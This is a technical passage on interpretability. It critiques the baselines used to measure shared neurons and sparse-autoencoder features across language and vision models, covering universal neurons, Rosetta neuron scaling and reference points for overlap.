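$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho^{(m)}_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho^{(m)}_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $M$ is the set of the other four networks, $\rho^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of network $m$, and $\bar\rho^{(m)}_{ij}$ is the correlation with mixture $j$.

The mixtures together contain the same information as the neurons and lose only the choice of axes, because a random square matrix can almost always be inverted. Suppose network B is a copy of network A with each layer's activations randomly rotated. B's neurons are then random mixtures of A's, so the excess correlation would be about zero even though the networks share every feature. Excess correlation therefore deflates overlap when it is used to measure which features both networks have learned. It suits the narrower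 question of whether both networks assign a feature to a single neuron.

The rotated basis can also remove agreement that the permutation null leaves in. Suppose all 4,096 neurons in a layer have a correlation of 0.2 with neuron $i$ and are otherwise independent. The best single neuron reaches 0.2, but the best of 4,096 random mixtures reaches about 0.6, because in a mixture whose weights are mostly positive, the shared signal adds up while the independent parts partly cancel. The excess correlation is about 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. A signal spread over many neurons, such as a general difference between code and prose, would raise the baseline in this way.

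Gurnee and colleagues classed only 1,253 of GPT2-medium's 98,304 neurons (1.3%) as universal, meaning that their excess correlation was above 0.5. The share was 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160m. The researchers suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT2-small and Pythia-160m have the same number of neurons. GPT2-small's percentage also implies about 1,530 universal neurons, more than in GPT2-medium, which has 2.7 times as many neurons in total.

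Two checks suggest these matches are not due to chance. For neurons above the cut-off, the best-match correlation differed by only 0.105 on average between the most and least similar of the four other networks. Neurons' best matches also tended to be at a similar depth, although the search covered every layer.

The count of universal neurons is weaker evidence of how many features the networks share. The most common type in Gurnee and colleagues' study activates on one particular word or part of a word (a token). Many of these neurons have near duplicates in the same network that respond to the same token, and the best-match rule counts each of them. The rotated-basis baseline shows that training gave the token its own neuron, but not that the network had to compute anything complicated to detect it, since every network receives the token directly as input.

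### An easier baseline for selective neurons

Random mixtures lose much of the rare, strong firing of real neurons. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's variation comes from extreme values, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. If $d$ independent neurons of equal variance each have a kurtosis of $3 + \kappa$, a random mixture of them has a kurtosis of about

$$3 + \frac{3\kappa}{d}.$$

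With 4,096 neurons and $\kappa$ = 1,000, mixing lowers the kurtosis from 1,003 to about 3.7. Real neurons are not independent, so their mixtures may keep more of the extreme values, but mixing still makes the distribution much closer to normal.

This limits how well a mixture can match a selective neuron. Suppose a neuron is either on or off and is on for a fraction $p$ of tokens. Its correlation with a normally distributed mixture is highest when the mixture takes its largest values on exactly those tokens. The maximum is

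$$\frac{\phi(z_p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

where $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$, and $\phi$ is the normal density.

| Share of tokens on which the neuron is on | Highest possible correlation with a normal mixture |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 |

A real neuron in the other network has no such limit, because it can be active on the same rare tokens. Suppose two neurons activate only in one rare kind of document, each on 90% of its tokens and independently of the other, and that each is therefore active on 1% of all tokens. Their correlation is 0.90, while no normal mixture can exceed 0.27. The excess correlation is at least 0.63, so the pair passes the cut-off of 0.5 even though the neurons are unrelated within those documents.

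Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are selective. Before the activation function, their values are usually negative but occasionally very positive, with high kurtosis, while those of other neurons look almost normally distributed. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that universal neurons respond to one specific feature. The easier baseline could account for part of the pattern, but only among neurons with raw correlations above 0.5, because a neuron needs at least that to pass when the baseline is positive. Sorting the neurons by raw correlation instead would show whether the universal ones are still unusually selective.

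The easier baseline is not a flaw if the claim is that the neuron axes are special, because the rotation is partly meant to remove the rare firing. For a claim that two neurons represent the same feature, a fairer baseline would keep the rare firing. One option is to choose random directions in the layer's input, pass each through the activation function, and adjust its offset until the artificial neuron fires as often as a real one.

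### Excess correlation during training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied excess correlation to five GPT2-small networks at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of neurons above each cut-off.

| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
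| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubles the share, while raising it to 0.6 more than halves it. The share therefore depends heavily on the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues remark that no cut-off is principled. However, the share grows over training at all three cut-offs.

The 5.71% is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16% for GPT2-small. Nandan and colleagues labelled neurons separately for each pair of networks and then averaged the percentages, while Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's excess correlation over the four networks before applying the cut-off. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 has an average of 0.475, so it is not universal under the earlier definition, but it passes in two of the four pairwise comparisons. The number of tokens and the stage of training also differ.

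Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The rate was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle ones. Some of the neurons that dropped out may have changed very little, because a small fluctuation can move a neuron across the cut-off.

The earliest checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through training, when the share had already reached 83% of its value at 300,000 steps, so it cannot show how much agreement existed at the start. Running the same procedure at step 0 would provide an untrained baseline with the same architecture, data and cut-off.

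Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero and found that this changed the networks' predictions substantially. They report that doing the same to all the other neurons had very little effect. This is surprising because the other neurons make up about 95% of the total, so zeroing them removes almost all of the feed-forward layers' output. The result needs replication before it can support the claim that a small set of shared neurons accounts for most of those layers' effect on predictions.

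### Rosetta Neurons at larger scale

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* uses untrained networks as a baseline and covers much larger models. It compares networks from different families at similar sizes, such as Pythia-6.9B with OPT-6.7B, and counts mutually matched neurons, which it calls Rosetta Neurons, without a correlation cut-off. The language models range from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, with 40,000 to 2 million neurons, and the vision models reach about 5 billion parameters.

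The number of matches $R$ grew with the number of neurons $N$ roughly as

$$R = cN^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7.$$

At these exponents, a network with 50 times as many neurons has about 7 to 15 times as many matches, so matches as a share of neurons fall to between 14% and 31% of the original value. Allowing matches among the $k$ most similar neurons raised the counts but left the exponents in a narrow range.

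The fitted curves explain about 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the counts, but a close fit is easier to get when each curve has only three to six points and a power law has two adjustable constants. The consistency across model families is better evidence. The one clear exception is DINOv3, a vision model whose counts did not rise steadily. The researchers suggest this may be because its training places extra constraints on intermediate layers.

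To explain the exponents, *Neuron Populations* models a network as dividing a limited budget among features. Feature $r$ has importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and $s_r$ measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. The network solves

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r), \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N.$$

At the optimum, $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is the same for every feature that gets part of the budget. If $r_0$ is the rank at which the budget runs out, then

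$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r \le r_0,$$

and $s_r = 0$ beyond it. For large networks, the total isolation is proportional to $r_0^{\beta}$. Since the budget is proportional to $N$, $r_0$ must grow as $N^{1/\beta}$. The number of features above any fixed level of isolation grows at the same rate, and these are the features that should match across networks.

Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of $\beta$ between 2 and about 1.4. The model shows how such growth could arise, but it does not predict the exponents, because the researchers did not measure $\beta$ independently for real text or images.

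In two baselines for the matching procedure, the number of matches showed no systematic trend with size. Untrained networks, initialized with each architecture's usual random weights, produced few matches. Trained networks with shuffled inputs produced about 20–100. These results make it unlikely that a larger pool of candidates alone caused the growth in matches seen in trained networks with unshuffled inputs.

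### Why the null counts are so low

The shuffled counts are far below the roughly $N/2$ mutual matches that independent similarities would give two networks with $N$ neurons each. When the networks have $N_A$ and $N_B$ neurons, the expected number is

$$\frac{N_A N_B}{N_A+N_B-1}.$$

For two networks with 40,000 neurons each, this is about 20,000. Even 100 matches would be only 0.5% of that. Inactive neurons can't plausibly explain the difference, since all but about 200 neurons in each network would have to be inactive.

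Hubs are a more likely explanation. Neurons within a network are correlated with one another, and shuffling the inputs preserves those correlations. In an extreme case, each network has one main signal, which its neurons carry to different degrees. After the shuffle, the similarities are

$$S_{ij} = c\,\alpha_i\beta_j,$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ describe how strongly the neurons carry their network's signal, and $c$ is the chance correlation between the signals. If $c$ is positive, every neuron in A with a positive $\alpha_i$ chooses the neuron in B with the highest $\beta_j$. Every neuron with a negative $\alpha_i$ chooses the one with the lowest. Two neurons in B take all the best matches, so there are at most two mutual matches, however large the networks are.

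Real networks have many signals, which would allow more matches than this. The explanation is an inference, because *Neuron Populations* does not report how many neurons share a best match. Counting the distinct best matches in the shuffled data would test it directly.

If hubs explain the low counts, the shuffled baseline may understate the number of false matches in the real comparison. Shuffling leaves only chance correlations, and a few hubs may dominate those. With aligned inputs, neurons also correlate through topics, words and positions, so a neuron without a true counterpart may correlate most with a neuron that has loosely related triggers instead of with a hub. If that correlation is the highest for both neurons, they form a false mutual match.

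For example, suppose 2,000 neurons in each network have true counterparts, and the similarities among the other 38,000 are weak and independent. Those 38,000 neurons would add about 19,000 false matches, and a shuffled count of 100 would not reveal them.

The growth rate is evidence against false matches on that scale. If the similarities were independent, the number of false matches would be about half the number of neurons and would grow in proportion to it, with an exponent of 1. The measured exponents are well below 1. But similarities that are neither independent nor dominated by hubs could also produce false matches whose number grows more slowly than the networks, so the exponents alone do not rule out false matches on that scale.

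The matched neurons' properties provide separate evidence. GPT-5.4, a vision-language model, was shown the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. It answered yes more often for matched neurons than for unmatched ones, and the gap widened with model size. In a check on random neurons, it identified further activating images with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. If nearly all the matches were accidental, matched and unmatched neurons should have looked alike. However, the difference does not show what proportion of the matches are true, because a minority of very clear matches could produce it.

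A correlation cut-off would be a simple improvement. With 10 million tokens, chance matches between frequently active neurons have correlations of about 0.0015, so even a cut-off of 0.1 would remove them. Removing weak matches caused by loosely related triggers would require a higher cut-off. Reporting the count at several cut-offs would show whether the growth comes from strong matches or from neurons paired only because no better match was available.

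### Untrained networks and SAEs

The low counts for untrained neurons do not carry over to SAEs. A neuron in an untrained network is a random mixture of its inputs, and an SAE is trained to undo such mixtures. If an untrained network represents each token by its own random vector, an SAE trained on its activations can assign a latent to each common token. A second untrained network has different random vectors, but its SAE can assign latents to the same tokens, and the activations of latents for the same token would be almost perfectly correlated across the two networks.

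Heap and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs on untrained networks in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. According to a summary by Lan and colleagues, the latents from transformers with random weights were about as interpretable as those from trained ones. The random-weight latents tended to respond to simple features such as single tokens, while the middle and later layers of trained models also produced more abstract latents. Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparsity of text itself may produce some of the simple latents. They studied whether people or automated methods can interpret the latents, not whether the latents match across networks, but single-token latents should match most easily.

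Lan and colleagues used a related control in their comparisons. They randomised the weights of Pythia-70m, except for the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, and trained SAEs on the result. They compared these with SAEs from the trained Pythia-70m. Both sets used 100 million tokens and the same settings. Explained variance averaged 0.71 for the randomised network and 0.75 for the trained one. As with the SAEs whose decoders were held near their random starting values, good reconstruction reveals little about what the network has learned.

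This control differs from an untrained network because it keeps the learned embeddings. Both networks start from the same token vectors, so some of their agreement may come from training, which would make the baseline too high. Randomising only one network has the opposite effect, since latents in the trained network that respond to context may have no counterpart in the randomised one. The control therefore tests what training in the later layers adds, but it doesn't measure how much two untrained networks would agree.

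The quality of the SAEs also affects the share of pairs that survives. Lan and colleagues trained the SAEs in the randomised comparison themselves, so the share that survives there should be compared with the 2–4% they kept with their own SAEs, not the 20–30% for publicly available ones. Using the larger figure would attribute to the network's training a difference that comes from the training of the SAEs.

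Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can give a very different baseline from comparing two untrained ones. Suppose 40% of a trained network's latents respond to single tokens and 60% to context, while 90% of an untrained network's latents respond to single tokens. Assume single-token latents have counterparts wherever possible, and two trained networks share half of their context latents.

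| Comparison | Overlap among the latents of the first network |
|---|---|
| Trained against trained | 70% |
| Trained against untrained | 40% |
| Untrained against untrained | 90% |

Subtracting the 40% gives the 30% that comes from context latents. Subtracting the 90% gives −20%, which would wrongly suggest that training reduced what the networks share. The untrained pair correctly measures the agreement that text and architecture produce on their own, but its latents differ in kind from those of the trained pair. This baseline is more useful when the comparison is between similar latents, for example by excluding single-token latents from both pairs and measuring the overlap among the rest.

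### Upper reference points

A low overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing the highest value the measure can reach. Comparing a network with itself should give every neuron a correlation of 1, but the excess correlation is 1 minus the baseline. A neuron whose best correlation with a random mixture is 0.5 therefore fails the cut-off even against an exact copy of itself. This is more likely for neurons that are active on many tokens, because mixtures can match them better. A self-comparison would show how many of GPT2-medium's 98,304 neurons could pass at all, and the 1,253 that did pass could then be reported as a share of that number.

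For SAEs, the natural upper reference is two SAEs trained on the same network from different seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found an overlap of 42% in its main comparison of this kind. If another pair of networks had an overlap of 25% under the same procedure, and untrained networks had 5%, the result could be placed between the two reference points:

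$$\frac{\text{overlap} - \text{lower reference}}{\text{upper reference} - \text{lower reference}} = \frac{25-5}{42-5} \approx 0.54.$$

This makes sense only if all three comparisons use the same kind of SAE, amount of training, similarity measure and pairing rule. The lower reference must also involve similar kinds of latents. Measured overlap between two separate networks can exceed the upper reference if SAEs recover their features more consistently than those of the network used for the reference.

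A fine-tuned copy of a network provides another high reference point, because fine-tuning usually changes a network much less than training a new one. Lan and colleagues compared Gemma-1-2B with its instruction-tuned version at layer 12. After filtering, which kept about 50% of the feature pairs, the SVCCA score was 0.84 and the RSA score was 0.25. Their best-known comparison of different models, Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, gave an SVCCA score of 0.70 and an RSA score of 0.195. Since two versions of the same model reach an RSA score of only 0.25, 0.195 is less low than it looks on a scale that ends at 1.

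The share of pairs that survive filtering separates the two situations less clearly. For Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version, Lan and colleagues kept 22% of pairs on average, close to the 20% that was typical for different models. The average appears to include comparisons between different layers, which would lower it. The geometric scores for this pair may also partly reflect how the SAEs were initialized. Both models' activation vectors have the same number of dimensions, so if their SAEs started from the same random weights, that could account for some of the similarity between the decoder vectors.
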